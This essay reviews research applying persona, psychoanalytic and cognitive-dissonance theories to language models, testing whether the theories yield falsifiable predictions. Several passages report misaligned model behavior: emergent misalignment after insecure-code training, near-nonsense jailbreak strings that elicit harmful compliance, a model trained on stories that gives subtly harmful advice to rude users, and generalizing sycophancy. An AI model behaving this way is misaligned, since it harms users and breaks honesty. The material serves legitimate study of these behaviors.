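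These findings also favor the persona account over the one in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which proposes that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment. This erosion account does not obviously explain why the same code would erode alignment less when the user has asked for it. Like the superego account, it has trouble explaining the misaligned base model, which the persona account can explain because a base model can already play malicious characters.

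The 20% figure may overstate the effect that any of these theories has to explain. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that the rate was only 6% on the 48 questions fixed in advance, and attributes the difference to selection. A theory tuned to produce 20% would therefore be partly tuned to the choice of questions.

### How the theory handles awkward findings

Under the heading "complicating evidence", Marks and colleagues discuss three kinds of behavior that do not look like any human character. They explain each one by saying that the underlying model is simulating the Assistant badly.

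Some models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the R's in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues compare this to a character in a story who gets the boiling point of water wrong. The writer may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right answer, and neither would count against Marks and colleagues' theory. Only an error with some other purpose, such as digits that carry a coded message, would count against it. The theory, defended this way, is compatible with almost any mistake, and the exceptions would be very hard to detect.

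A second problem is that models sometimes contradict themselves. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues guess that the model combines two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one who is knowledgeable and one who says no to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. This kind of explanation could fit nearly any contradiction, since it is easy to name two conflicting traits afterwards. But the guess about trick questions could be turned into a prediction. If it is right, telling the model that the question is sincere should make the contradiction rarer.

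The third case is the strings of near-nonsense, found by automated search, that make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suggest that these strings exploit bugs in the underlying model. The search looks for strings that make the answer open with something like "Sure", and a character who has begun by agreeing will probably go on to help. The appeal to bugs is compatible with any string having any effect on the opening words. The rest of the explanation would be wrong if models usually refused after a willing opening, but anyone who thinks of a model as a plain text predictor would also expect them to comply.

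Karl Popper called a repair to a theory ad hoc if nobody could test it independently of the problem it was meant to fix. The first reply comes closest to being ad hoc.

In an experiment of their own, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task that Claude prefers and one that it avoids, and cut the message off just before the result. The model completed it with the preferred outcome 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Over many variants, the base model gave each outcome about a 50% chance. Claude's bias is odd because the model was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues consider that the model itself may have acquired preferences, that it may be telling a story in which things go the Assistant's way, or that the Assistant's traits may be leaking into other characters. Their theory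 does not determine which of these explanations is right.

### Tests since February 2026

The first study to report a success for the theory came out a month later. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) derived from the theory the predictions that base models should already represent emotions and that methods from clinical psychology should work on models. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that convey an emotion without any emotion words, such as a table set for two beside an urn, and 96 neutral ones. He then trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six small models, three of them base models. The classifiers separated emotional from neutral scenes almost perfectly in all six. When used to pick out one of eight emotions, they scored 0.988 on the base version of Llama-3-8B and 0.981 on the post-trained version, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

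The results are newer than the theory, so it wasn't built to fit them, but they support it very little because almost anyone would have expected a model trained on human writing to represent emotion, even without a theory of personas. The second prediction is closer to a recommendation, and it is hard to say what would have refuted it. The theory also did not predict the more surprising result, that post-training made one model organize its representations more by emotion and another less.

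*Story Imprinting* (September 2026) is a harder test. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the helper is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. The retrained model gave such advice in 16% of test conversations with rude users, on subjects the stories had not covered, and never gave it to polite users. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

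In another experiment, the stories showed a helper's like or dislike of spreadsheets only through body language. Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 43% of the time after neutral stories, 66% after the "like" stories and 16% after the "dislike" stories.

It is not clear that the persona selection model predicted any of this. In training, the Assistant wrote stories when users asked for them. A competent storyteller would do that, so the rule about training gives little reason to expect sabotage. A defender could cite the Pangolin result, in which the model learned about an assistant from descriptions of that assistant, but these stories were only about humans. The researchers say their results "complicate this picture", partly because many of the habits that carried over were arbitrary.

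One such habit was mentioning bees when told not to do something. The researchers wrote stories in which helpful characters do this, while dismissive characters mention crows instead. After training on both, the Assistant mentioned bees in about 50% of conversations and crows in about 10%. When a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, told the model to be dismissive, it mentioned crows more often than bees. This fits the persona account quite well, since it suggests that the model represents the Assistant much as it represents a human character with similar manners.

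The 2026 statement of the theory did not specify which similarities would matter, so it did not predict the effect of university prestige. Characters with mugs and sweatshirts from elite universities passed on their habits 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for otherwise identical characters whose mugs and sweatshirts came from less famous universities. In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs had no significantly greater influence than stories about humans, which fits poorly with the theory's emphasis on fictional AIs as role models. The researchers suggest an explanation that doesn't require the model to select a character, in which it learns to link an internal state to a behavior and repeats the behavior whenever a similar enough state occurs.

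Another September study bears on the theory less directly, because it concerns personas that a user requests in a prompt. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, varied 57 attributes, such as tolerance for risk, and measured how much each one shifted a model's choice between two answers. They compared seven pairs of models, each with an earlier and a later stage of training, to calculate how much training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect.

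In one model, OLMo-3, these patterns predicted answers to 45 new questions significantly better than a single multiplier for all attributes. But when the researchers rescaled the pattern from one pair of models for another, it did worse than the single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases, significantly so in 29. They write that persona effects can be "predictable without being portable". Under the persona selection model, post-training refines a character, but the theory does not specify whether different developers' training will change the effects of such attributes in the same way. These results suggest that a psychological regularity found in one model may need rechecking in another.

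### A fitted line that forecasts new models

In November 2026, a group at Carnegie Mellon University published a rule that does predict amounts. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one topic, such as medicine, and measured how often they then gave unsafe advice on another, such as home repair. They did the same for sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. The two rates follow what they call a *probit-linear* relationship:

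Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The researchers fit the intercept α and the slope β to the data for each pair of topics. For example, if α were −0.5 and β were 0.8, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe repair advice about 31% of the time. If it gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time, it would give unsafe repair advice about 62% of the time.

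To test the rule, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four of the five models and used it to forecast the fifth, leaving out each model in turn. The standard measure of success is R², which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than always guessing the average. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. These forecasts have use-novelty by design, even though the researchers already had all the data, because they set α and β without using the fifth model's results. Other researchers had already found the general shape of the rule in 2021, for the accuracy of classification models.

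There were exceptions. When the training topic was extreme sports and the new topic was medicine, OLMo-3's slope was only 0.16, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66. The slope for unsafe advice also depended on which layers the researchers trained. The behavior spread less when they trained only the last few layers, which are the final stages of the model's processing, than when they trained only the first few. The choice of layers made almost no difference for sycophancy.

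The persona account predicted that unsafe advice would spread, since a person who gives reckless medical advice is probably reckless about other things. It did not settle how far the advice would spread, why the relationship is so similar across models, or why the choice of layers matters for one trait but not the other. Mukherjee and colleagues use "persona" to mean only a consistent pattern of behavior that someone could describe briefly, and the rule works without any assumption about characters.

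However, the rule can't forecast anything without measurements from other models, and each new pair of topics needs its own line. It also doesn't explain why insecure code should be less harmful when it is requested, which the persona account explains easily. The rule and the persona account could be combined. If reckless medical advice suggests a reckless character more strongly than reckless sports advice does, it should spread further to other topics at the same rate of unsafe answers. For this to count as a prediction, someone would have to measure how strongly each kind of advice suggests such a character, and publish the expected order of the slopes, before training the models.

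## Deriving a prediction that could fail: psychoanalytic theories

Nobody can publish a prediction in advance until they have got one out of the theory, and it has to be one that could turn out wrong. For a borrowed theory, this takes four steps:

1. State what the theory claims about people.
2. Write down every bridging assumption you need to get from people to the model, such as "training a model to refuse requests is a form of repression".
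3. Name the results that the theory and these assumptions forbid, with numbers where you can.
4. Swap the outcome. Imagine that the same experiment had the opposite result, and try to explain that result with the same theory. If the second explanation comes as easily as the first, you do not have a prediction yet.

The last step matters especially for psychoanalysis, which has a concept to explain almost every reversal. In *reaction formation*, for example, people defend against a feeling by showing its opposite. An interpreter who uses this concept can call a chatbot hostile whether it is rude to its users or unfailingly sweet.

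### The man who drowns a child

The best-known version of this complaint comes from a 1953 lecture by the philosopher Karl Popper. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffers from repression and that the second has achieved *sublimation*, which means turning a forbidden impulse to some worthy use. Alfred Adler, a former associate of Freud's, traced much of human behavior to feelings of inferiority. An Adlerian can say that both men feel inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue.

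Popper could not think of any behavior that Freud's or Adler's theory would fail to explain. Their followers saw this as a strength, but he thought it was a weakness. He contrasted the two theories with Einstein's, which implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend by a definite amount. Astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse could have found that it didn't.

Popper's example is a little unfair because the two men are different people, and a theory may explain different behavior by different histories. Popper needed to show that a Freudian who knew all about one man's history still could not predict what he would do. So when you swap the outcome, you should hold everything else fixed, including the model, its training and the prompt.

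### Grünbaum and the analyst's suggestions

Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science, replied in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984) that many of Freud's claims are testable. Freud thought nobody develops paranoia without repressed homosexual desire. If he was right, paranoia should become rarer as a society becomes more tolerant of homosexuality, because fewer people will need to repress that desire. Freud also knew what sort of patient would contradict his theory. In 1915 he published the case of a woman who believed her male lover was persecuting her, and his title described the case as running counter to the theory.

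After a second interview, though, Freud decided that the woman's original persecutor was an older woman, so the case fit the theory after all. The prediction about tolerant societies depends on the assumption that tolerance reduces repression, which a Freudian could drop if paranoia did not decline. Grünbaum was right that Freud's theory rules out some outcomes, but its defenders also have to accept that the theory failed when one of them occurs.

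Grünbaum thought the real fault was in the evidence. Freud relied mostly on what patients said during analysis, and an analyst can influence that without meaning to, by asking leading questions or showing more interest in some answers than in others. A patient who reports a memory that fits the theory may only be saying what the analyst seems to want to hear. Freud had already answered this objection in 1917, arguing that an interpretation would not cure a patient unless it matched something real in them. But this reply works only if nothing except a correct interpretation can cure a neurosis, and Grünbaum pointed out that people also recover with other treatments, or with none. He concluded that good tests would mostly have to take place outside the consulting room.

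A prompt can influence a language model in much the same way. When a researcher writes "you are the client and I am the therapist", the model can draw on the therapy transcripts and memoirs in its training text, and its developers have rewarded it for giving people answers they like. It is probably easier to lead than most patients. But unlike Freud, the researcher can start the same model afresh hundreds of times, change one thing the therapist says, and measure how much the answers change.

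### Language models as therapy clients

The most thorough attempt to do this is *When AI Takes the Couch*, which a team at the University of Luxembourg first released in December 2025 and revised in July 2026. The researchers told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that they were therapy clients, and asked them about early life, relationships, failure and the future, using questions from a list for human therapists. They then gave the models, still in the role of clients, more than twenty psychological questionnaires.

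No prompt described training as traumatic, but the models often did. Gemini compared the people who rewarded and corrected it in training to strict parents, and its safety corrections to "algorithmic scar tissue". It described *red teaming*, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior, as gaslighting. ChatGPT told a more guarded story about the strain of having to refuse people, and Claude repeatedly declined to be a client.

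Some of the questionnaire scores were extreme. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 88 out of 100 on a test of dissociation, for which 30 is a common warning level in people. But the scores depended on the format. In its extended thinking mode, ChatGPT scored 80 on a worry questionnaire, the highest possible score, when given one question at a time, and 16, the lowest possible, when given the whole questionnaire at once. The researchers link such drops to the models recognizing the test.

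The revised version adds 525 controlled sessions, which the researchers used to compare three explanations:

- **A therapy script.** The model is playing a client, so the themes should decline sharply without the therapy language or the client role.
- **Build-up.** Each answer supplies material for the next, so the themes should be weak at first and disappear when the conversation starts again.
- **A stable tendency.** The model is disposed to describe itself in terms of training, evaluation and constraint, so the same themes should recur in fresh conversations and other settings, though the interviewer's manner may change how emotional they sound.

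Coders who did not know the conditions checked each answer for eleven themes, such as shame, vigilance and fear of replacement. The four experiments went as follows.

| What the researchers varied | Sessions | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| The visible history of the conversation, the interviewer's warmth, and whether the interview was for therapy or a biographical article | 200 | Removing the history barely changed the total number of themes. Themes increased during continuous conversations and declined over a series of fresh ones. |
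| An interruption after the fifth question | 100 | A correction that denied any shame or fear did not reduce the themes. An instruction to answer afresh reduced them for the next few answers, mostly in Gemini. |
| Limits on expression, or a performance review in place of therapy | 125 | Banning talk of training cut explicit mentions of it from 17.1% to 1.1% of answers. Shame stayed at about 43%. |
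| The interviewer's manner before a seven-question anxiety test | 100 | Average scores out of 21 were 13.1 with a warm therapist, 14.0 with a cognitive therapist, 0.04 with a neutral interviewer and 0 when the prompt invited the model to deny having feelings. |

The researchers conclude that the models have a stable tendency they call an "alignment conflict schema". They do not claim that the models suffer or have an inner life.

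### What the results could have ruled out

To support this conclusion, *When AI Takes the Couch* includes a scorecard that marks whether each of ten results is consistent with each explanation. The stable tendency is consistent with nine of them, the most of any explanation, and the researchers write that neither a therapy script nor build-up can explain the full pattern. But the scorecard doesn't mark any result as inconsistent with either of those two explanations. Their weaker marks are for mixed evidence or for no distinct prediction.

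One of the ten could hardly have come out differently. The researchers compared the first answer in a continuous conversation with the first answer in a series of fresh ones, and found an average of 2.33 themes in both. Neither conversation has any history at that point, so the model is answering the same prompt, and the matching averages are no evidence for a stable tendency. The number of themes is slightly more informative, because if themes only built up over a conversation, there should be few in the first answer.

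The word ban provides only weak evidence for Freud's idea that repressed material comes back in disguise. When the researchers banned talk of training, paraphrased accounts of it rose from 22.3% to 29.1% of answers, but this could easily have been chance. The prompt also told the models to translate any such ideas into everyday language, so a model that paraphrased was following instructions.

Psychoanalytic theory could explain either outcome of the correction. The therapist told the models, as an authoritative fact, that they had no feelings of shame and did not see their training as punishment, but the models kept producing the same themes. An analyst could call this resistance. If the models had dropped the themes, the analyst could have called it compliance, or said that the conflict was now hidden. In 1937 Freud answered the complaint that psychoanalysis plays "heads I win, tails you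 lose" by saying that a patient's yes or no proves very little either way, and that an analyst should look for indirect confirmation, such as new memories. That standard is reasonable but hard to apply to a model that can invent a suitable memory for any question. The researchers also mention a more mundane explanation, that the themes persisted because the correction itself brought up punishment and shame.

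The performance review did put the claim of a stable tendency at some risk, because the themes might have disappeared there. They didn't, and Grok produced significantly more of them. However, the prompt included questions about which failures the models worried about, how they handled pressure, and how they related to the people who evaluate them. The last question drew the most themes in the therapy sessions too. Almost anyone would expect an AI to talk about evaluation when answering it.

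None of the three explanations is psychoanalytic, and the researchers did not use a psychoanalytic or clinical theory to rule out any result in advance. But you can derive a prediction from ordinary clinical thinking. If past injuries have left a person with serious anxiety, it should not vanish when a different interviewer asks the questions. Under the bridging assumption that the anxiety test measures the same thing in models as in people, models that average 13 with one interviewer should not average near zero with another. In the 25 sessions with the neutral interviewer, the models scored one point in total. So either the models have no lasting anxiety of this kind or the test does not measure it. An interpreter could say instead that the models hid their anxiety from a cold stranger, but then high and low scores would both be signs of anxiety.

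Grünbaum's objection fits these results much better. The warm therapist told the model that it was a client and could fully trust the therapist. The neutral interviewer called it a respondent and avoided reassurance, so role and warmth both differed. In the cognitive therapy sessions, which produced the highest average, the therapist had already asked the model thirteen times to find something in its answer that sounded like a "global negative belief", so a high anxiety score afterwards is not very surprising.

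Warmth didn't always have the same effect, either. In the first experiment, Gemini produced far fewer themes with a warm interviewer than with a neutral one. A psychoanalyst could easily explain this, since Gemini had said in an earlier session that it had learned that "warmth is often a trap". If warmth had drawn out more themes, as it did in the anxiety experiment, the analyst could have said that the model felt safe enough to confess.

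Nobody seems to have replicated the study independently, but the researchers have released their transcripts and code. They suggest giving the models other identities as a further control. For example, you could ask the same questions of a model playing a trainee nurse. If the nurse talked as much about evaluation and having to be useful, the cause would probably be the questions rather than how the developer trained the model.

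### A psychiatrist's forecasts

In Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a psychiatrist held about 20 hours of sessions with the model and found a relatively healthy personality with neurotic traits, such as exaggerated worry and compulsive compliance. Anthropic also published expectations about how the model would behave outside the sessions.

One prediction is that the model will probably judge its own behavior accurately even when it faces internal conflicts. You could test this by giving the model tasks with and without conflicting instructions, asking it afterwards what it did, and checking its answers against the record. If it was much less accurate after the conflicting tasks, the prediction would be wrong.

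Another forecast is that the model will function at a high level while carrying distress, which it will probably suppress in order to perform. Both an upset model and a perfectly calm one would fit this forecast, because calm can be read as suppressed distress. The forecast also includes the claim that suppression "may limit behavioral adaptability". That is closer to something measurable, but because of the word "may", the claim would still hold if adaptability were not limited.

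The psychiatrist also wrote 400 emotionally charged prompts designed to provoke eight defenses, such as denial and projection, along with 75 control prompts that involved no conflict. Another Claude model scored the answers and found a defense in 2% of them, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4, an older model. The most common defense was intellectualization, or thinking too much in order to avoid a feeling. Applying this to Claude requires the bridging assumption that a long, thoughtful answer stands in for a feeling, but developers also train models to answer this way. If the judge found as much intellectualization in answers to the control prompts, it would be detecting a writing style. Anthropic doesn't report a separate figure for those prompts.

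### Lacanian readings

Most psychoanalytic writing about language models follows Jacques Lacan, a French psychoanalyst who held that the unconscious is structured like a language. His theory is appealing here because, if the unconscious consists of relations between words, a system built out of such relations might have something like one, even without a body or a childhood.

*The Subject of AI* (Black and Johanssen, 2025) discusses two conflicting Lacanian accounts of AI from 2023. Liam Magee and colleagues argued that a model "represses" the outputs it treats as less relevant, and that a chatbot wants its user's approval. Heimann and Hübener agreed that AI systems exclude material, but said that it never comes back as it does in people, through symptoms, dreams and slips of the tongue. This disagreement is useful because researchers could check whether the excluded material comes back.

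In *A Large Language Model is Structured Like The Unconscious*, Geal (2025) describes the models as both perverse and psychotic, in Lacan's senses. They are perverse because they present a partial view of the world as the neutral product of calculation, and psychotic because they fail to recognize gaps in what they know. The second claim can be tested by asking a model about real and invented people. If it reliably declined to describe the invented people and answered correctly about the real ones, it would seem to be recognizing its gaps, contrary to the claim. A defender could reply that "I don't know" is just another phrase the model has learned to produce. But then the model would count as psychotic whether it invented an answer or admitted ignorance, and neither result could count against the claim.

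Black and Johanssen object to searching for a subject inside the machine. People become subjects, in the psychoanalytic sense, by being born into a world of language that others have made, and through early relationships, conflict and trauma. They argue that none of this applies to a chatbot, so psychoanalysts should study people's relations with AI instead. They describe ChatGPT as a particularly convincing stand-in for Lacan's *big Other*, an imagined authority that we address whenever we speak and that we suppose has the answers.

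This is a strong objection to treating a model as a patient, but a weaker one to using psychoanalysis to predict what a model will write, since a persona, like Hamlet, can behave as if shaped by a childhood it never had. Applying a theory of human desire to the people who use chatbots requires fewer bridging assumptions, but it doesn't guarantee that the theory can fail. Black and Johanssen interpret both the amazement of people who use ChatGPT and the fear of those who avoid it as signs that they imagine it to be all-knowing.

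### Whether interpretation aims to predict

Many people who write this way would say they never aimed to predict anything. The philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Paul Ricoeur, writing about Freud in the 1960s, treated psychoanalysis largely as interpretation, closer to reading a text than to physics. Grünbaum rejected this defense. Telling someone that a repressed wish made them forget a name is a claim about what caused the forgetting, and it can be false.

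Some interpretive work doesn't claim to predict AI behavior. Black and Johanssen say they want to open up conceptual space, not to define what AI is. A reading like theirs can point out something others have missed or suggest a question for an experiment. It can't be faulted for failed predictions, but it can't be credited with successful ones either, and citing it as evidence about how a model will behave would be a mistake.

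Other writers do claim to make predictions. *Machine Psychoanalysis*, an essay by Brenner on the American Psychoanalytic Association's website, proposes a method for assessing how mature an AI system is. Brenner says developmental maturity "predicts values holding under pressure". But one of his criteria for maturity is that a system's values persist when its incentives change. If maturity is measured that way, the prediction is true by definition. For the prediction to be one that could fail, you would have to rate the systems' maturity on something else, publish the ratings, and only then put the systems under pressure.

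Brenner also asks whether the software he builds around a model, to give it memory and development, behaves consistently when he swaps in a different model. The answer could be disappointing, because if it doesn't, whatever maturity he found belongs to the model and not to his software.

### An invented test of repression

The following experiment is invented, to show what the four steps look like when someone carries them out.

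According to psychoanalytic theory, a topic that people repress comes back in disguise when their guard is down, above all in dreams.

**The bridging assumptions.** There are three:

- Training a model to avoid a topic is a form of repression.
- Writing fiction lowers the model's guard, as dreaming lowers a person's.
- A story in which relatives quarrel over what an absent person has left behind, without any mention of a will or an inheritance, is a disguised return of the topic of inheritance.

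In the experiment, researchers fine-tune a model on 5,000 conversations in which a user brings up inheritance and the assistant changes the subject without naming it. They fine-tune a control copy of the same original model on 5,000 similar conversations in which the assistant avoids gardening. Each model then writes 2,000 short stories about families, from prompts that mention neither topic. Judges who don't know which model wrote which story count the disguised inheritance quarrels.

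**The forbidden result.** The theory predicts that the model trained to avoid inheritance will write these stories at least five percentage points more often than the control model. The prediction fails if the difference is less than three points.

This test is fairly severe. Suppose 10% of the control model's stories contain such a quarrel. If the training had no effect, a difference of three percentage points or more in the predicted direction would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. If the training raised the rate to 15%, the measured difference would fall short of three points only about 3% of the time.

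Suppose instead that the model trained to avoid inheritance writes disguised quarrels in only 4% of its stories. A Freudian might say that the repression had succeeded completely, and Freud did allow for this when he wrote in 1915 that successful repression mostly escapes our examination. To rule out this reply, the researchers have to state in writing, before they train anything, that they will count a lower rate as a failure. A defender could still blame one of the bridging assumptions afterwards, for example by denying that fiction is like dreaming, but it would be clear which assumption they had given up.

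The experiment would also bear on the disagreement among the Lacanians. If they accepted the three assumptions, a clear rise would count against Heimann and Hübener's view that what a machine excludes does not return.

Even if this prediction came true, repression would not be the only possible explanation. A model may have to keep track of a topic to avoid it, and that alone could make the topic show up in its stories, without any conflict or forbidden wish. To favor repression over this explanation, a Freudian would need a further prediction, perhaps that an avoided topic shows up more if the model used to bring it up often unprompted than if it rarely did.

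## Ruling out simpler explanations: the cognitive dissonance experiments

A correct prediction doesn't support a borrowed theory if people who had never heard of the theory would have predicted the same thing. General relativity implies that apples fall, but nobody counted this in Einstein's favor, because Newton's theory implies it too. In 1974 the philosopher Alan Musgrave proposed the rule that a result supports a new theory only if the theory's best existing rival did not predict it. Unlike use-novelty or endorsement novelty, this rule doesn't depend on how the theorist reached the theory or on who believed it.

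Jarrett Leplin proposed a similar *uniqueness condition* in 1997. In his view, a result is novel for a theory only if, when the theory first predicted it, no other theory gave a viable reason to expect results of that kind.

The condition that a theory be alone in predicting a result is too strict if taken literally. Suppose three theories are equally probable, two of them make a result certain, and the third gives it a 10% chance. If the result occurs, the probability of each of the first two rises from 33% to 48%, although neither was alone in predicting it. The condition also makes credit depend on who publishes first, since a theory that yields the same prediction a week later gets no credit. It can also be too lenient in a new field, where a theory may be alone in predicting a result only because nobody has worked out the alternatives.

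Research on language models is a young field in this sense, so it helps to keep a few standard rival explanations in mind and ask how likely the result would have been under each.

### Three standing rivals

The simplest alternative explanation is that a model continues the tone of its context. Praise for someone is usually followed by more praise, so a model that has just written a page praising someone should continue to praise them. If this is all that happens, the tone should carry over equally, regardless of who wrote the page or why.

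A model may also show the same effects as people because it imitates them. A psychological theory could still predict the model's behavior, but its success would be little evidence that the theory's mechanism, such as discomfort at one's own inconsistency, operates inside the model.

Finally, the model's training data may have described the theory. In that case the model should show the effects that textbooks describe, including any that don't occur in people.

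When textbooks describe people accurately, it is hard to tell whether a model is imitating human behavior or reproducing what it has read about that behavior. Cognitive dissonance is a useful case because the textbooks may be wrong on an important point.

### Essays about Putin

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs, attitudes and actions conflict, and that they often relieve it by changing an attitude. In a 1959 experiment, students spent a long time turning pegs on a board. The experimenter then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student that the task was fun. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but the students paid $1 had no such excuse, so they came to believe that the task hadn't been so bad.

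Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. They asked people to write an essay supporting a position they opposed, and either stressed that this was voluntary or told them to do it. According to the theory, people who were told to write the essay have an excuse for what they wrote, so their attitudes should change less.

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o for cognitive dissonance. In their first study, the model wrote 50 essays in favor of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 about the normal distribution as a control. After each essay, the researchers introduced what they called an unrelated task. They told the model to ignore the essay and give its true view of Putin on four seven-point scales, which covered such things as his leadership and his effect on Russia. Because GPT-4o's ratings drifted between days and accounts, they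 always ran one prompt of each type together, on the same account and day.

The essays had a large effect anyway. The standard measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Compared with the control essay, a favorable essay raised the ratings by d = 2.16 and a hostile one lowered them by d = 1.80.

Lehr and colleagues saw that continued tone could explain this, so they designed a second study, with 900 runs, to separate that explanation from dissonance. In half of the runs, they told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that they already had plenty of one kind and the other would be more useful. In the rest, they ordered it to write a particular essay. If GPT-4o were only continuing the essay's tone, being given a choice should make no difference, since it writes the same kind of essay either way.

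| Essay | Average rating of Putin, no choice | Average rating, choice | d against control, no choice | d against control, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 0.85 | 1.24 | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 | | |
| Hostile | −0.91 | −1.08 | 1.37 | 1.83 |

The ratings are standardized, so that 0 is the average over all the runs and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

Measured against each group's own control, choice increased the effect of both favorable and hostile essays by about a third. Favorable essays shifted ratings by 0.95 without choice and 1.24 with it, and hostile essays shifted them by 0.81 and 1.09. Choice seems to matter much less for hostile essays if you compare the runs with and without choice directly. The difference is then d = 0.98 for favorable essays and 0.25 for hostile ones, and the hostile difference narrowly misses significance if you use only the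 model's numerical answers. But this direct comparison doesn't account for the control ratings, which choice also raised slightly.

About three quarters of the full shift therefore occurred without any choice. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that this is unusual in human studies, and that the model continuing in the tone of its essay may account for part of the effect. To test whether the model wrote better essays when it had a choice and was then persuaded by them, they had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Adjusting for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice.

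The cognitive dissonance paper describes its effect sizes as enormous by human standards, but the comparison is misleading because Cohen's d divides the difference between group averages by the spread within the groups. Human volunteers hold a range of opinions, while every run here came from the same model, and repeated answers from one model tend to vary less. A modest change in the average can then produce a very large d.

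### Who risked what

Lehr and colleagues published their prediction, made before they knew the results of the second study, that it would make no difference whether someone ordered GPT-4o to write an essay or let it choose. They reasoned that GPT-4o is a machine and presumably has no sense of self.

This prediction failed, and the researchers concluded that GPT-4o has "some functional analog to the human sense of self", though they added that this was probably a kind of mimicry and not a sign of consciousness. But their prediction had assumed both that GPT-4o has nothing like a self and that only something with a self would be sensitive to choice. They gave up the first assumption and kept the second, which is at least as doubtful, because a model that imitates people or was trained on text about dissonance could respond to choice without having a self.

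Dissonance theory implies the opposite of what they predicted, given the bridging assumption that GPT-4o's stated attitudes change the way a person's do. The theory does well on use-novelty here, because Festinger did not build it to fit GPT-4o and any psychology student could have derived the effect of choice from a textbook.

But while the experiment could support dissonance theory, the opposite result would hardly have counted against it. If choice had made no difference, psychologists would have said that dissonance requires a self and that GPT-4o doesn't have one, which is roughly what Lehr and colleagues expected to say. The experiment was a stronger test of the continued-tone explanation, and the results ruled that out as a complete account.

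### The critique and the reply

A few months later, three psychologists published a letter in the same journal as the study, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) made two objections to the study.

They first argue that a "context window effect" is not a rival hypothesis, because everything a model writes depends on its context window, including any response to choice. Describing that response in terms of a self only adds an interpretation. They also point out that small, arbitrary changes in a prompt can greatly alter a model's answers, and that the study gives no evidence that the effect of choice is different from these effects.

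The first half of this objection is too broad. If the context can explain any result, it predicts none in particular, so it doesn't weaken the evidence for a theory that did predict one. The point about arbitrary changes is stronger, because the two prompts differed in wording as well as in whether they offered a choice, and another pair that differed as much might also have changed the ratings. Still, you would expect an arbitrary effect of wording to push all the ratings in the same direction, and the offer of a choice mostly pushed the favorable and hostile ratings further apart. Testing twenty versions of each prompt would help settle this.

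Cummins and colleagues support their second objection with new data. Dissonance is about one's own actions, so it should matter who wrote the essay. They repeated the first study three times, and in half of the conditions they supplied the essay themselves instead of having the model write it. They ran the first repeat through the chat website, the second through the programming interface, and the third by pasting the whole exchange into a single message, with labels showing who had written what. In every condition, the ratings followed the tone of the essay, whoever wrote it.

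This is good evidence that much of the original shift had nothing to do with dissonance, though dissonance may still have caused some of it. People also change their minds after reading other people's essays, and nobody concludes from this that dissonance doesn't exist. The model could shift in every condition and still shift more after writing its own essays. Cummins and colleagues also repeated only the first study, which did not vary choice, so their letter doesn't explain the one result that continued tone had failed to predict.

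In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff complain that people often dismiss language models as "just" next-token predictors without specifying which capacity the models lack. Cummins and colleagues avoid this fault by naming a capacity, telling one's own text from someone else's, and their experiment bears on it. But the labels in a chat identify which messages are the model's own, and further experiments are needed to test whether the model uses those labels.

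In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and they reject the charge of treating it as a person. They also present new data that they say invalidate the evidence against them. Their answer about mimicry narrows the disagreement considerably, because both sides can then accept that GPT-4o feels no discomfort, leaving the question of what it is mimicking.

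### What people did in 39 laboratories

When Lehr's team designed the experiment, most psychologists would have called the effect of choice on people well established. One earlier review had put the average effect in experiments of this type at d = 0.81, but many of the classic studies were tiny. A well-known 1983 study had ten people per group, and its effect was an implausibly large 2.40.

In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated that experiment, with improvements, on 4,898 students in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. One group wrote arguments for a policy that students usually dislike, in most places higher tuition fees, after a reminder that this was voluntary. A second group was told to write the same kind of essay, and a third wrote a neutral essay. The researchers registered their methods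 and main analyses before collecting data.

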